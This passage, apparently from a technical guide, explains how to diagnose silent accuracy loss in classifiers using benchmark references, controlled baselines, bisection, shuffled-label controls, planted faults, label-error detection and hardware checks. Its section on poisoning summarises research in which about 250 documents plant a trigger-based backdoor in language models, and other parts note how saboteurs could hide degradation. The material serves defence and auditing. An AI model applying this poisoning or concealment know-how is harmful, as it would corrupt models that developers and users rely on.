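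The investigator of a silent failure has to look instead for a program that learns too slowly. MLPerf has little need to check for slow learning, because it already lengthens a competitor's time, but the same records can reveal it. One benchmark trains R-GAT, a classifier for items in a large network of links, to 72% accuracy. With batches of 4,096 examples, the reference implementation needs an average of 0.79 of a pass through the data, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Suppose a suspect program needs 0.87 of a pass.

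If the reference average comes from 20 runs, the gap between it and one new run has a standard deviation of 0.035 × √(1 + 1/20) = 0.036. The suspect is 2.2 standard deviations too slow, which is suspicious but could be bad luck. If ten runs of the suspect average 0.87, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.035 × √(1/10 + 1/20) = 0.014. The suspect is then almost six standard deviations too slow, which chance can't plausibly explain.

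The batch size must match as well. With batches of 262,144, the R-GAT reference needs 2.47 passes, about three times as many.

A program can reach the target and still be faulty. MLPerf stops timing when the program reaches the target, so it passes both a classifier that would level off at 76% and one that would go on to 77%. Mattson and colleagues also note that the effect of a less precise number format may appear only after tens of passes through the data. An investigator should therefore also train both programs to the end and compare their final accuracies.

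#### The current suite

MLCommons' requirements for new reference implementations are also a good checklist for a team that wants to preserve its own. The code must run in a container with every library version frozen and include a script that verifies the dataset. Training should be deterministic if possible. The data must remain available until a year after the benchmark's last use.

MLPerf has moved away from image classifiers. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) added two language models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, in version 6.0. NVIDIA's results table covers seven benchmarks in that version, none of which is an image classifier. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* describes two additions in version 6.1: further training of a language model, and a model that predicts sequences of user interactions. Anyone checking an image classifier against MLPerf must therefore use the retired ResNet-50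 reference, and may first have to get its old software running.

### An independent rewrite

A rewrite can expose faults that the first two comparisons miss. If the suspect program and the reference use the same data loader, for example, any bug in it affects both. A developer who works from a written description without seeing the code is unlikely to make the same mistake. If the rewrite averages 94% accuracy over several training runs and the original averages 92%, the original probably has a fault. The investigator can then load the rewrite's weights into the original and compare the outputs layer by layer.

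An implementation can match the reference and still be wrong, because both developers may have misread the same vague sentence in the description. Teams that enter MLPerf often rewrite the reference implementation, but they can read its code and so can copy its mistakes. Two correct implementations can also give different results if the description is incomplete. For example, "ResNet-50 with momentum 0.9" fits at least five networks and two momentum formulas.

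### When the reference had a better recipe

A published accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the network. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet for an unmodified ResNet-50 trained without extra data. The recipe used 600 passes through the data, a newer optimizer, a different loss function and stronger random changes to the images, including blending pairs of them. Shorter versions reached 79.8% with 300 passes and 78.1% with 100.

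A team that trains ResNet-50 by an older recipe and gets 76% has met MLPerf's target but is 4.4 points below the published 80.4%, possibly without any bug. The investigator can separate the effect of the recipe from that of a fault by running the team's recipe in trusted code. If the team's program instead scores 74.5% and the trusted code averages 76.0% with the same recipe, the recipe accounts for 4.4 points of the 5.9-point gap to the published result. The other 1.5 points need another explanation, unless they are within run-to-run variation.

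Someone can also exploit this ambiguity to hide a deliberate loss by choosing an easy reference. A supplier whose classifier could reach 80% might deliver one that scores 76% and truthfully say that it meets a recognised target. The customer should therefore agree on the reference and the recipe before seeing the result.

### When the reference is wrong or missing

Two programs that call the same faulty library function will return the same wrong answer. For example, comparing CPU and GPU outputs would have missed nearly all of the silent PyTorch bugs that Zhang and colleagues found. A comparison is more informative when the programs share less code, though that also makes harmless differences more likely.

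Someone who can edit the suspect program may also be able to edit the team's copy of the reference, or a library that both use. The investigator should download a fresh copy from the original publisher, check its hash against a published one, and run it on a machine that the team doesn't manage. Even an untouched reference can be wrong, as the DAWNBench team's second sample program may have been.

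A new task has no reference implementation, so the best substitute is to run the same training code on a familiar task, such as CIFAR-10, and compare the result with a known one. This can expose a general bug in the training code, but it can't reveal problems with the new task's data or with settings chosen for that task.

A mismatch also doesn't show which program is wrong. If two programs use different values of ε, each value may be a normal default, and the correct one is the one used to train the network. In the earlier example, the investigator traced the fault to one normalisation layer through the comparison, but had to run a second test and read the code to find the stray line.

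## Swapping one component at a time

A reference implementation may differ from the suspect program in dozens of ways. The team's own last good version usually differs in fewer, and the investigator can undo those differences one by one. Each swap creates a controlled baseline, a comparison model that differs from the suspect model in a single known way.

The investigator can check out the old code from version control, restore the old training data from a snapshot, load the old settings file, start an old container to get the old library versions, or move the job to another machine. Everything else has to stay the same, including the test set and the scoring code. This can be awkward because old code may crash with new libraries or silently ignore a setting that was added later.

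Swapping the machine or libraries that serve predictions needs no retraining, so a paired test on the same weights is enough. Swapping anything that affects training requires retraining the model several times, because results vary from run to run.

### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose accuracy has fallen from 94.0% to 92.4% since the last good version, and the team has changed both the training code and the training data. The investigator trains every combination with five seeds and tests all 20 models on the same examples. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points. These invented results are the averages:

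| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| New code | 93.8% | 92.4% |

The new data lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with either the old code (94.0 to 92.6) or the new code (93.8 to 92.4). The new code lowers accuracy by 0.2 points with either dataset. Together, these effects account for the whole fall of 1.6 points.

Each effect is the difference between the average of ten runs and the average of the other ten, so its standard error is

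0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.13 points.

The data effect is more than ten standard errors from zero. The code effect is 1.5 standard errors from zero, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.1, so the new code may be harmless or may have a small fault of its own.

The two-by-two design is efficient because every run counts toward both effects. Testing the changes separately, with ten runs of the old version, ten with only the code changed and ten with only the data changed, would give the same precision but take 30 runs. The two-by-two design also avoids equivalent fixes, where an unrelated change happens to restore the accuracy. It compares only versions that the team used, and shows both that the new data lowers the old program's accuracy and that the old data restores the new program's accuracy.

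#### Interactions

An interaction occurs when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose the new code shrinks large images by dropping pixels, where the old code averaged them. The old images were already the right size, so the new code leaves them unchanged. The new dataset contains large images, which the old code handles well. Accuracy might then be 92.4% in the cell of the table that combines the new code with the new data, and 94.0% in the other three. Someone who put only the new code or only the new data into the old version would see no drop in accuracy.

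To measure an interaction, the investigator subtracts the code effect with the old data from the code effect with the new data. This gives −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0 in the first table and −1.6 − 0 = −1.6 in the resizing example. Because the result combines four averages of five runs each, its standard error is 0.3 × √(4/5), or 0.27 points, twice that of the main effects. An interaction of less than half a point could easily go unnoticed, and measuring one as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs.

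Mixing versions can also create a fault that neither version has. If the new dataset stores pixel values from 0 to 1, the new code won't divide them by 255, but the old code still may. The old code would then do badly on the new data. Before training a mixed version, the investigator should look at what enters the network, as Karpathy recommends.

With five components there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Training each combination once, with a different seed each time, still gives every main effect a standard error of 0.11 points, because each effect compares 16 runs with the other 16. If 32 runs are too many, the investigator can restore the old versions of two or three components at the same time and split that group only if accuracy recovers.

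### Searching the change history by halves

The two-by-two comparison shows that the data is at fault, but not which change to the dataset did the harm. Suppose the dataset has changed 200 times, through new deliveries of images, corrections to labels and so on. The investigator trains on the dataset as it stood after change 100. The harmful change is among the last 100 if accuracy is still good, and among the first 100 if it is bad. Each training halves the number of possible changes, from 200 to 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so eight trainings are enough. Programmers call this bisection, and the version-control program Git has a command for it.

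Bisection assumes that every version before the harmful change is good and every later one is bad. According to *Time Travel* (2025), that assumption rarely holds in practice, partly because the same test on the same version can give different results.

Run-to-run variation causes this problem for classifiers. Suppose good versions average 94.0% and bad ones 92.6%, and the investigator calls any result below 93.3% bad. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, one training run gives the wrong answer about 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong answer in eight steps is about 8%. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the chance is 12% at each step and 65% over the whole search. A single wrong answer discards the half that contains the harmful change, and the search then identifies a harmless one with no sign of the error.

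Averaging four trainings at each step would bring the 65% back down to 8%, but the search would take 32 trainings. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) points out the same drawback for software tests that sometimes fail by chance. *bayesian bisection* (davecturner, 2024) describes a ten-step search that would have taken about four days. One misleading early run would have cast doubt again on all the versions that later runs had seemed to clear.

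A better method is to keep a probability for every change and update it after each training run. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a result of 93.1% is only about twice as likely from a bad version as from a good one. Plain bisection would treat it as proof that the version is bad, while the Bayesian method only doubles the odds, so later results can still correct a misleading one. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026), a free tool, works this way. Its announcement gives the example of a machine-learning pipeline whose pass rate on a test drops from 95% to 75%.

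The starting probabilities need not be equal. *BISCEPTER* (2026) reports that in three large software systems, the newest 0.69% of changes introduced half of the bugs. Searching recent changes more closely reduced the number of steps by 26% on average, equivalent to about two of eight training runs. The reduction may be smaller for silent failures, because people can take months to notice one, and by then the harmful change is no longer recent.

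Some shortfalls have no single cause. If 20 deliveries of badly labelled images each lower accuracy by 0.07 points, the total loss is 1.4 points, and bisection will identify only the delivery that takes the total past the threshold. Training on four or five versions spread evenly over the history shows whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually. Someone who wanted to harm the classifier could spread the damage in the same way. If accuracy varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, confirming that one delivery lowered it by 0.07 points would take nearly 300 trainings with that delivery and as many without it.

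#### A fault in the last good version

Both methods measure only the difference between an old version and a new one. If somebody flipped labels before the team trained the "good" version, both datasets contain them and the comparison can't detect them. The classifier might be capable of 95.5%, but the investigator would stop after restoring it to 94.0%.

A still older version may help, if the team has kept one. Otherwise the investigator needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the team's history, such as an independent rewrite or retraining on a subset of examples that people have checked.

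### Majority-class and simple-model baselines

A majority-class baseline ignores the input and always gives the most common answer. If 1,880 of 2,000 test scans are healthy and 120 show a tumour, calling every scan healthy gives 94.0% accuracy. A classifier that finds 60 of the tumours and raises 92 false alarms makes 152 errors, which gives 92.4%. A fall from 94.0% to 92.4% could therefore mean that a useless classifier had started to work. Balanced accuracy, which gives both categories equal weight, would rise from 50% to 73%.

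A simple model, such as logistic regression, is a more demanding baseline. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability. For images, the inputs can be the numbers that an existing network computes from each picture. If the simple model beats the full network on the same data, the network's training probably has a fault.

The simple model can also help locate a fault in the data. Logistic regression shares almost none of the network's training code, so if it also loses a point or more when trained on the new data, the data is the likely cause. It trains in seconds or minutes and varies very little between runs, so it is well suited to bisection. The investigator could search all 200 versions of the dataset in an afternoon, then confirm the result by training the real network a few times.

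This test works only if the fault also affects the simple model. Randomly flipped labels may barely change that model's performance, because their effects tend to cancel out when a model has few weights and many training examples. The new dataset may therefore still be faulty even if the simple model does equally well on both.

### The shuffled-label control

In the shuffled-label control, the investigator shuffles the labels and retrains the model. A score well above chance can reveal leakage, but it may also point to an error in the training or evaluation procedure, according to *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to reuse published models.

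Chance accuracy depends on the mix of categories. In the tumour example, a model that has learned nothing can still reach 94% accuracy, so balanced accuracy or AUC is a better measure.

The result also varies between shuffles, especially in small datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested simple classifiers that use the outputs of existing networks to diagnose dementia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One classifier scored 0.836 at separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and averaged 0.503 over 100 shuffles of the labels, with a spread of 0.073. Another, which separated Alzheimer's from a different dementia, scored 0.670 with the real labels and 0.517 ± 0.106 with shuffled ones.

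The p-value compares the real score with the shuffled ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The p-value was 0.0099 (1/101) for the first classifier, because none of the 100 label shuffles did as well as the real labels. It was 0.099 (10/101) for the second, because nine shuffles did. The second classifier may not have learned anything about the difference between the two diseases.

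The investigator has to retrain after each shuffle. A common shortcut keeps the original predictions and shuffles only the labels used to score them, but *bioLeak* (2026) explains that this only tests whether the predictions are related to the labels, so both a good classifier and a leaking one will pass. The paper also reports a test on synthetic data with no real signal, where any score above chance must come from leakage. A clean pipeline scored about 0.50, and one with a planted leak scored 0.99.

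*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) shuffles labels by person to detect when scans from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, which ordinary shuffling misses. If a patient has ten scans, all ten get the same random label. These labels are unrelated to disease, but a classifier that recognises a patient from the training set can repeat that patient's label, so a score reliably above chance shows that it is identifying people. The same method can detect near-duplicates, as long as all copies of an image get the same label.

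A result at chance is weaker evidence. According to the dementia study, its shuffling tests don't rule out every form of leakage or confounding. For example, if one hospital sends most of the Alzheimer's patients, the classifier may learn to recognise that hospital's equipment. Shuffling also breaks the link between equipment and diagnosis, so the control would score at chance and the problem would go unnoticed.

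### Planting faults on purpose

An investigator who suspects a particular fault can put it into a copy of the last good version and see what happens. The planted fault should be about as harmful as the real one. Flipping half of the labels would leave very different traces from flipping 5%, so the investigator adjusts the severity until the copy loses roughly as much accuracy as the suspect. Training it with five seeds then gives a signature, the pattern of results that the fault usually produces. Typical signatures for three common faults are:

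| Planted fault | During training | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of training labels flipped | Training accuracy stays lower for most of the run, because networks tend to learn wrong labels last | Test accuracy falls, and many of the training examples with the highest loss have flipped labels |
| Wrong normalisation in the prediction program | Normal | Test accuracy falls, but recovers when the training program prepares the test images |
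| Training cut short | Accuracy is still rising at the end | Training and test accuracy are both low, and recover with further training |

In the two-by-two example, the loss follows the data. If training accuracy is also lower than usual, the first row is the closest match. That would be a reason to inspect the labels next, but it wouldn't prove that they are wrong, because blurred images could produce much the same pattern.

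Planted faults also show how good the team's tests are. If the team plants 20 different faults and its tests catch 14, a clean result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The team should also run the tests on several healthy retrainings, since a test that always raises an alarm would catch all 20.

#### What mutation testing has found

Software engineers call this method mutation testing. A copy with a planted fault is a mutant, and a test that exposes the fault "kills" it. *DeepMutation* (2018) was an early proposal to apply the method to neural networks by planting faults in the data, the training program or the trained weights.

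*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 kinds of fault from three studies of real mistakes, whereas the faults in *DeepMutation* did not come from such a study. Its tool plants 24 of the 35 kinds, including changed labels, missing training data, a lower learning rate and a different number of passes through the data. The tool trains the original and the faulty model 20 times each. It counts the fault as caught if the difference in accuracy has a p-value below 0.05 and is at least half a standard deviation.

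With 20 trainings on each side, the second condition makes no difference, because a gap must already be at least 0.6 standard deviations to be significant in an ordinary comparison of averages. For a classifier with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, that is about 0.2 points.

The team tried the tool on five systems, including a handwritten-digit reader, a speaker recogniser and a program that steers a simulated car. They tested 670 fault settings in 13,400 training runs. In the digit reader, changing roughly 3% of the labels in the most common category was enough to produce a detectable difference on the training examples. Changing the dropout rate never produced a detectable difference, and neither did removing the validation set, which may affect only what the developer sees. Lowering the learning rate affected four of the systems but made no detectable difference to the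 speaker recogniser at any setting.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of test examples matters. The team made a weak version of the digit test by keeping only the 4,813 of 10,000 images on which the model was completely confident. It then counted how many of the faults detectable on the training examples each test could also detect:

| System | Full test set | Weak test set |
|---|---|---|
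| Digit reader | 100% | 12% |
| Speaker recogniser | 85% | 47% |
| Gaze estimator | 93% | 62% |
| Steering program | 77% | 0% |

These figures exclude kinds of fault for which 20 trainings gave too little statistical power, including eight for the digit reader, so the full tests are less thorough than the first column suggests. The gap between the columns is still large. A test made of easy examples can show high accuracy while missing most faults, and anyone who wanted to hide a degraded classifier could choose such a test. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates new test inputs that catch planted faults the existing ones miss.

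#### Cheaper ways to plant faults

Retraining makes the method slow. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a case in which *DeepCrime* needed more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier. They reduced the number of planted faults by up to 55.6% by keeping only settings that earlier experiments had shown to be hard to catch and similar to real faults. For a team whose training run takes a week, even three faults with five seeds each would take 15 weeks on the same machines. That team would have to use a smaller model, whose signatures may differ from those of the full model.

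Planting the fault directly in the trained weights avoids retraining, but the results can be erratic. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used an older tool to reverse the output of some neurons in a digit classifier. When they applied this fault twice to the same trained classifier, the two faulty copies differed in accuracy by 44 points. When they applied it to two separate trainings of the classifier, the difference was 63 points. Their own tool weakens connections instead, repeats each fault until the average accuracy is stable, and produces faulty copies 61 times faster than *DeepCrime*.

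Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a network to predict how a fault introduced before training would have changed a classifier's final weights. They built 25,252 pairs of healthy and faulty classifiers from 71 programs, and held back nine of the programs to test the network. On 12 real faults, the classifiers it predicted behaved more like the real faulty ones than those produced by an older tool that alters weights directly. But they weren't significantly better than a baseline that changed the weights by the same amount in a random direction. Twelve cases may be too few to reveal a modest advantage, but so far there is no clear evidence that predicting the direction of the change makes the altered classifiers more like real faulty ones.

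#### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The value of a signature depends on whether real faults leave the same traces. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski compared planted faults with 86 real ones in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). They trained each version five times and recorded how often the prediction for each test example changed from right to wrong.

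One of their measures is overlap. For each example, they take the smaller of the two frequencies, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger ones, so identical behaviour gives 1. Suppose a planted fault spoils image A every time and image B half the time, while the real fault spoils B every time and C half the time. The smaller frequencies add up to 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the overlap is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2.

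Faults planted before training were more realistic than faults planted in the weights. They had the highest median overlap for 64 of the 86 real faults, though the team counted ties as wins for the pre-training faults. But the typical overlap for each kind of fault was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Part of the mismatch is chance, since two sets of five training runs with the same fault would also spoil somewhat different examples. Another part comes from comparing single faults with combinations. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that *DeepCrime* plants one fault at a time, while real programs may have several.

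An investigator should therefore not expect a planted fault to spoil the same images as the real one. Broader features, such as the shape of the learning curve or the gap between training and test accuracy, are probably safer to compare, though they also fit more explanations.

Even an exact match to a signature can't show whether a fault was accidental or deliberate, because anyone could use *DeepCrime*'s published list of common mistakes to choose a fault that looks like an ordinary error.

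## Faults in data, hardware and stored weights, and their deliberate counterparts

In the two-by-two example, the new training data lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The quickest way to look for the reason is to count the examples in each category, the blank or missing files, and the duplicates in each delivery of images. If the share of tumours drops from 6% to 3% in one delivery, the investigator examines that delivery first. If the counts look normal, the investigator checks the labels next.

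### How wrong labels spread

Some wrong labels are random slips. Others are systematic, as when an annotator misreads the instructions, and sometimes a person flips labels on purpose. Each tends to leave its own pattern:

| | Random slips | Systematic annotator error | Deliberate flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | All, at similar rates | Pairs that look alike or have vague definitions | Whichever ones the person wants to harm |
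| Sources | All | One annotator, team or hospital | Accounts or suppliers that the person controls |
| Dates | Throughout | From a change of staff or instructions onward | Often in bursts, while the person has access |
| Effect on accuracy | Often small, if there is plenty of data | A loss in the affected categories | A loss in the targeted categories, or a small loss everywhere |

A short calculation explains the last row. Suppose there are two categories, and scans of a certain appearance show a tumour with probability p. The best possible classifier answers "tumour" whenever p is above 0.5. If random slips flip every label with probability e, the share of these scans with a tumour label becomes

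p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, p′ is 0.74. As long as e is below 0.5, p′ is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so the best answer stays the same. If 30% of tumours get the label "healthy", by mistake or on purpose, but no healthy scan gets the label "tumour", then p′ = 0.7p, which is above 0.5 only if p is above 0.71. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly will miss every tumour in scans with p between 0.5 and 0.71.

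Random label errors reduce the accuracy of real networks more than this calculation suggests, because the networks can memorise wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, randomly changed some of CIFAR-10's training labels, at rates that differed between categories, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. It scored about 79% on the original test set when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and about 60% when 40% were wrong.

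### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels with a model that has itself learned from the faulty data. It has five steps:

1. Divide the training data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, let it predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. Calculate a threshold for each category, which is the average probability that the model gives to that category on the examples that carry its label.
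3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there is one, treat it as the likely true category. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table with given labels as rows and likely true categories as columns. Examples off the diagonal are suspected errors.
5. Remove the suspects and retrain, giving more weight to the categories that lost many examples.

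The thresholds matter because models are often more confident about some categories than others. Suppose the model gives healthy scans an average probability of 0.95 for "healthy" and tumour scans an average of 0.60 for "tumour". If a scan labelled "healthy" has a tumour probability of 0.65, its label is suspect because 0.65 is above the tumour average. If a scan labelled "tumour" has a healthy probability of 0.90, its label is not suspect because 0.90 is below the healthy average.

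When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy from about 79% to 91%. When 40% were wrong, it found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 77% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removal and retraining raised accuracy from about 60% to 87%. When 70% were wrong, accuracy after cleaning was only 32% to 42%.

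Those are good detection rates, but they still mean many false alarms. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20% noise means 10,000 wrong labels. Finding 86% of them with 67% of the flags right means flagging about 12,800 labels, including about 4,200 of the 40,000 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10.6%. If only 5% of the labels were wrong and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 30% of the flags would be right. The real share would probably be higher, because a model that learns from cleaner labels should raise fewer false alarms, but someone should still check the flagged examples before deleting them. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 flagged images from ImageNet's original training set, 58% had a problem, such as a plain error, several objects in one picture, or overlapping categories.

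They also tried the method on a million Amazon reviews, with a simple model that had to predict one, three or five stars. Without cleaning, accuracy rose from 83.9% after 5 passes through the data to 86.3% after 20, then fell to 84.4% after 50. With cleaning, it kept rising, to about 90%. A test score that falls as training continues is a useful sign of wrong labels, though a small dataset can produce the same pattern. The size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary datasets, because the team deliberately included many reviews that the method had already flagged. They estimated that about 24% of the labels in this sample were wrong, compared with less than 4% in the full collection.

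The theory behind confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category, but annotators make more mistakes on blurred scans than on sharp ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

The method also tends to miss consistent errors, as with the document collection in the section on held-out tests. Someone could exploit this by labelling every tumour from one hospital "healthy", because the model can learn to recognise the hospital's scanner and repeat the label.

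### Retraining on a small trusted subset

To catch consistent labeling errors, people have to relabel some examples without seeing the old labels. For example, an investigator could draw 5,000 training scans at random, have two specialists label each from a written definition, and ask a third to settle disagreements. The investigator would then train one group of models on these scans with the old labels and another with the new labels, using five seeds for each group. As explained earlier, the test labels have to be trustworthy too.

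The models differ only in their training labels, so comparing them gives a controlled baseline. Comparing a model trained on the trusted subset with one trained on the full dataset would not isolate the effect of the labels, because 5,000 scans will usually produce a worse model than 50,000, whatever the labels. If the new labels give 91.0% and the old ones 89.5%, the old labels lower this small model's score by 1.5 points. The full model may lose less if the label errors are random, since more data helps to average them out, but it will probably lose about as much if they are systematic.

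If the two groups score the same, the labels are probably not the main problem, and the investigator should look at the images or the mix of categories. However, the subset can miss a fault that affects few examples. If 100 of 50,000 labels were flipped, a random subset of 5,000 would contain about ten of them.

### Tracing a bad prediction back to training examples

An investigator can also start from a mistake and look for the training examples that taught it. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example. If η is the learning rate and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, one step of plain gradient descent on z changes the loss on another example x by about

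−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x).

If the loss gradients for a training example z and a test input x point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on x. Suppose the classifier has labelled a scan of a tumour "healthy". For each of several saved versions of the model, the investigator calculates the gradient for that scan as if "healthy" were its correct label, then takes the dot product with the gradient of each training example. The training examples with the highest totals across the saved versions contributed most to the wrong answer. Looking up the training examples whose values in the network's last hidden layer are closest to those of the misread scan needs less computation.

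A ranking always has a top 100, even if nothing is wrong with the data, so the investigator needs to compare those 100 examples with what chance would produce. If one delivery makes up 4% of the training data, about four of the top 100 should come from it. If 60 do, that delivery is worth inspecting. The investigator can then retrain without it, using several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. Northcutt and colleagues used this control on ImageNet and found that removing flagged images gave better accuracy than removing random ones in nearly all their experiments.

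The formula is an approximation, and many examples usually contribute a little to each prediction, so retraining without the suspected examples gives much better evidence than the ranking.

### The attacks on Gmail's spam filter

Anyone with a Gmail account can supply labels to the spam filter by reporting messages as spam or not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) describes advanced groups of spammers who regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the effect on the filter's accuracy, so the account is much stronger evidence that people try this than that it works on a filter of that size.

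Poisoning the training data can work on a smaller spam filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a free filter, useless. A more targeted version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

Bursztein recommends three defences, which also help an investigator. The first is to limit how much of the training data any user or small group can supply. The second is to run each new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and see how many answers change. The third is to keep a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release. If a new version suddenly let through more spam, the investigator would examine the reports collected since the previous version.

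Even when the reports are plainly false, their source may not be obvious. Bursztein writes that attackers often give fake support to legitimate content, either to hide what they are doing or to get an innocent person punished. A company whose advertisements benefit from false "not spam" reports may have had nothing to do with them.

### How few documents a poisoning needs

Poisoning doesn't always lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave when an input contains one of the triggers described earlier, and held-out tests are unlikely to include those triggers. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a vast number of documents for a large model.

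Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

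A random audit has almost no chance of finding so few poisoned documents. If the largest model's 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. Confident learning is also likely to miss a backdoor in a classifier, because the trigger predicts the false label well.

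The result is limited because gibberish is easy to produce and notice, and the largest of these models was small by commercial standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. But Souly and colleagues got similar results when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Such a backdoor doesn't change how the model handles normal inputs, so it can't explain a general fall in accuracy from 94.0% to 92.6%. It could explain a failure on a few odd inputs that users have complained about.

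### Why structured errors are not proof

Honest labelling errors can form patterns, so finding wrong labels in only two categories, from one supplier and within one month, may suggest sabotage but doesn't prove it. The largest groups of suspected label errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet's training set included 645 images labelled "projectile" that seemed to belong under "missile", and 433 with the reverse problem. Tubs and bathtubs were also mixed up, and one kind of swimsuit had two separate categories. These patterns arose without bad intentions because the categories overlapped.

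Labeling errors that cluster by source or date can also be accidental. A supplier may hire new annotators in March and give them a badly worded guide. In the Gmail example, a new screen layout that put "not spam" where people expected "delete" would also produce a burst of false reports, though from a much wider range of accounts.

Neither absurd nor random-looking label errors show whether the mislabelling was deliberate. Northcutt and colleagues point out that an annotator is more likely to call a leopard a jaguar than a bathtub. Absurd errors therefore look more suspicious, but a bug can label leopards "bathtub" just as easily as a saboteur can, for instance by sorting the images in one order and the labels in another. Errors that look random may also be deliberate, because a saboteur can choose labels at random.

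A small experiment can test whether honest confusion caused the labeling mistakes. The investigator mixes the disputed images with others and gives them to new annotators with the original instructions. If the new annotators make the same mistakes, the instructions or the images probably caused them. If they label nearly all of the disputed images correctly, honest confusion becomes less likely, but a careless worker or a software bug could still have caused the original mistakes.

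### Silent data corruption

Data-centre memory stores extra bits that let it correct one wrong bit and detect two. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, explains that this protection doesn't cover a GPU's arithmetic circuits. A defective circuit can therefore return a wrong number without triggering an error. The defect may be permanent or appear only at certain temperatures or workloads.

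The harm depends largely on which bit is wrong. A number in the bfloat16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its scale, and seven fraction bits. If the number is 0.01, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%, flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles it to 0.02, and flipping the highest exponent bit makes it larger than 10³⁶.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a classifier trained on eight GPUs for two days would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of such an interruption. Undetected corruption adds to the risk, which is also very uneven, since a team with one defective GPU may run into the fault repeatedly. Still, when investigating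 a small classifier, it makes sense to check hardware late unless the shortfall is tied to a particular machine.

#### What real faulty machines do

Nearly all the recent research concerns language models, which train on far more hardware than most classifiers do. Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that made the arithmetic exactly repeatable, so only faulty hardware could cause a difference. The paired models' losses stayed nearly identical while their weights drifted apart. In one pair, the weights matched exactly for 450 steps before they began to drift.

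The drift may be less alarming than it sounds. Summers and Dinneen's networks also drifted apart after a one-bit change to one starting weight, but ended with much the same average accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the weights drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. They conclude that the errors mainly trigger the drift and that the training process then drives it.

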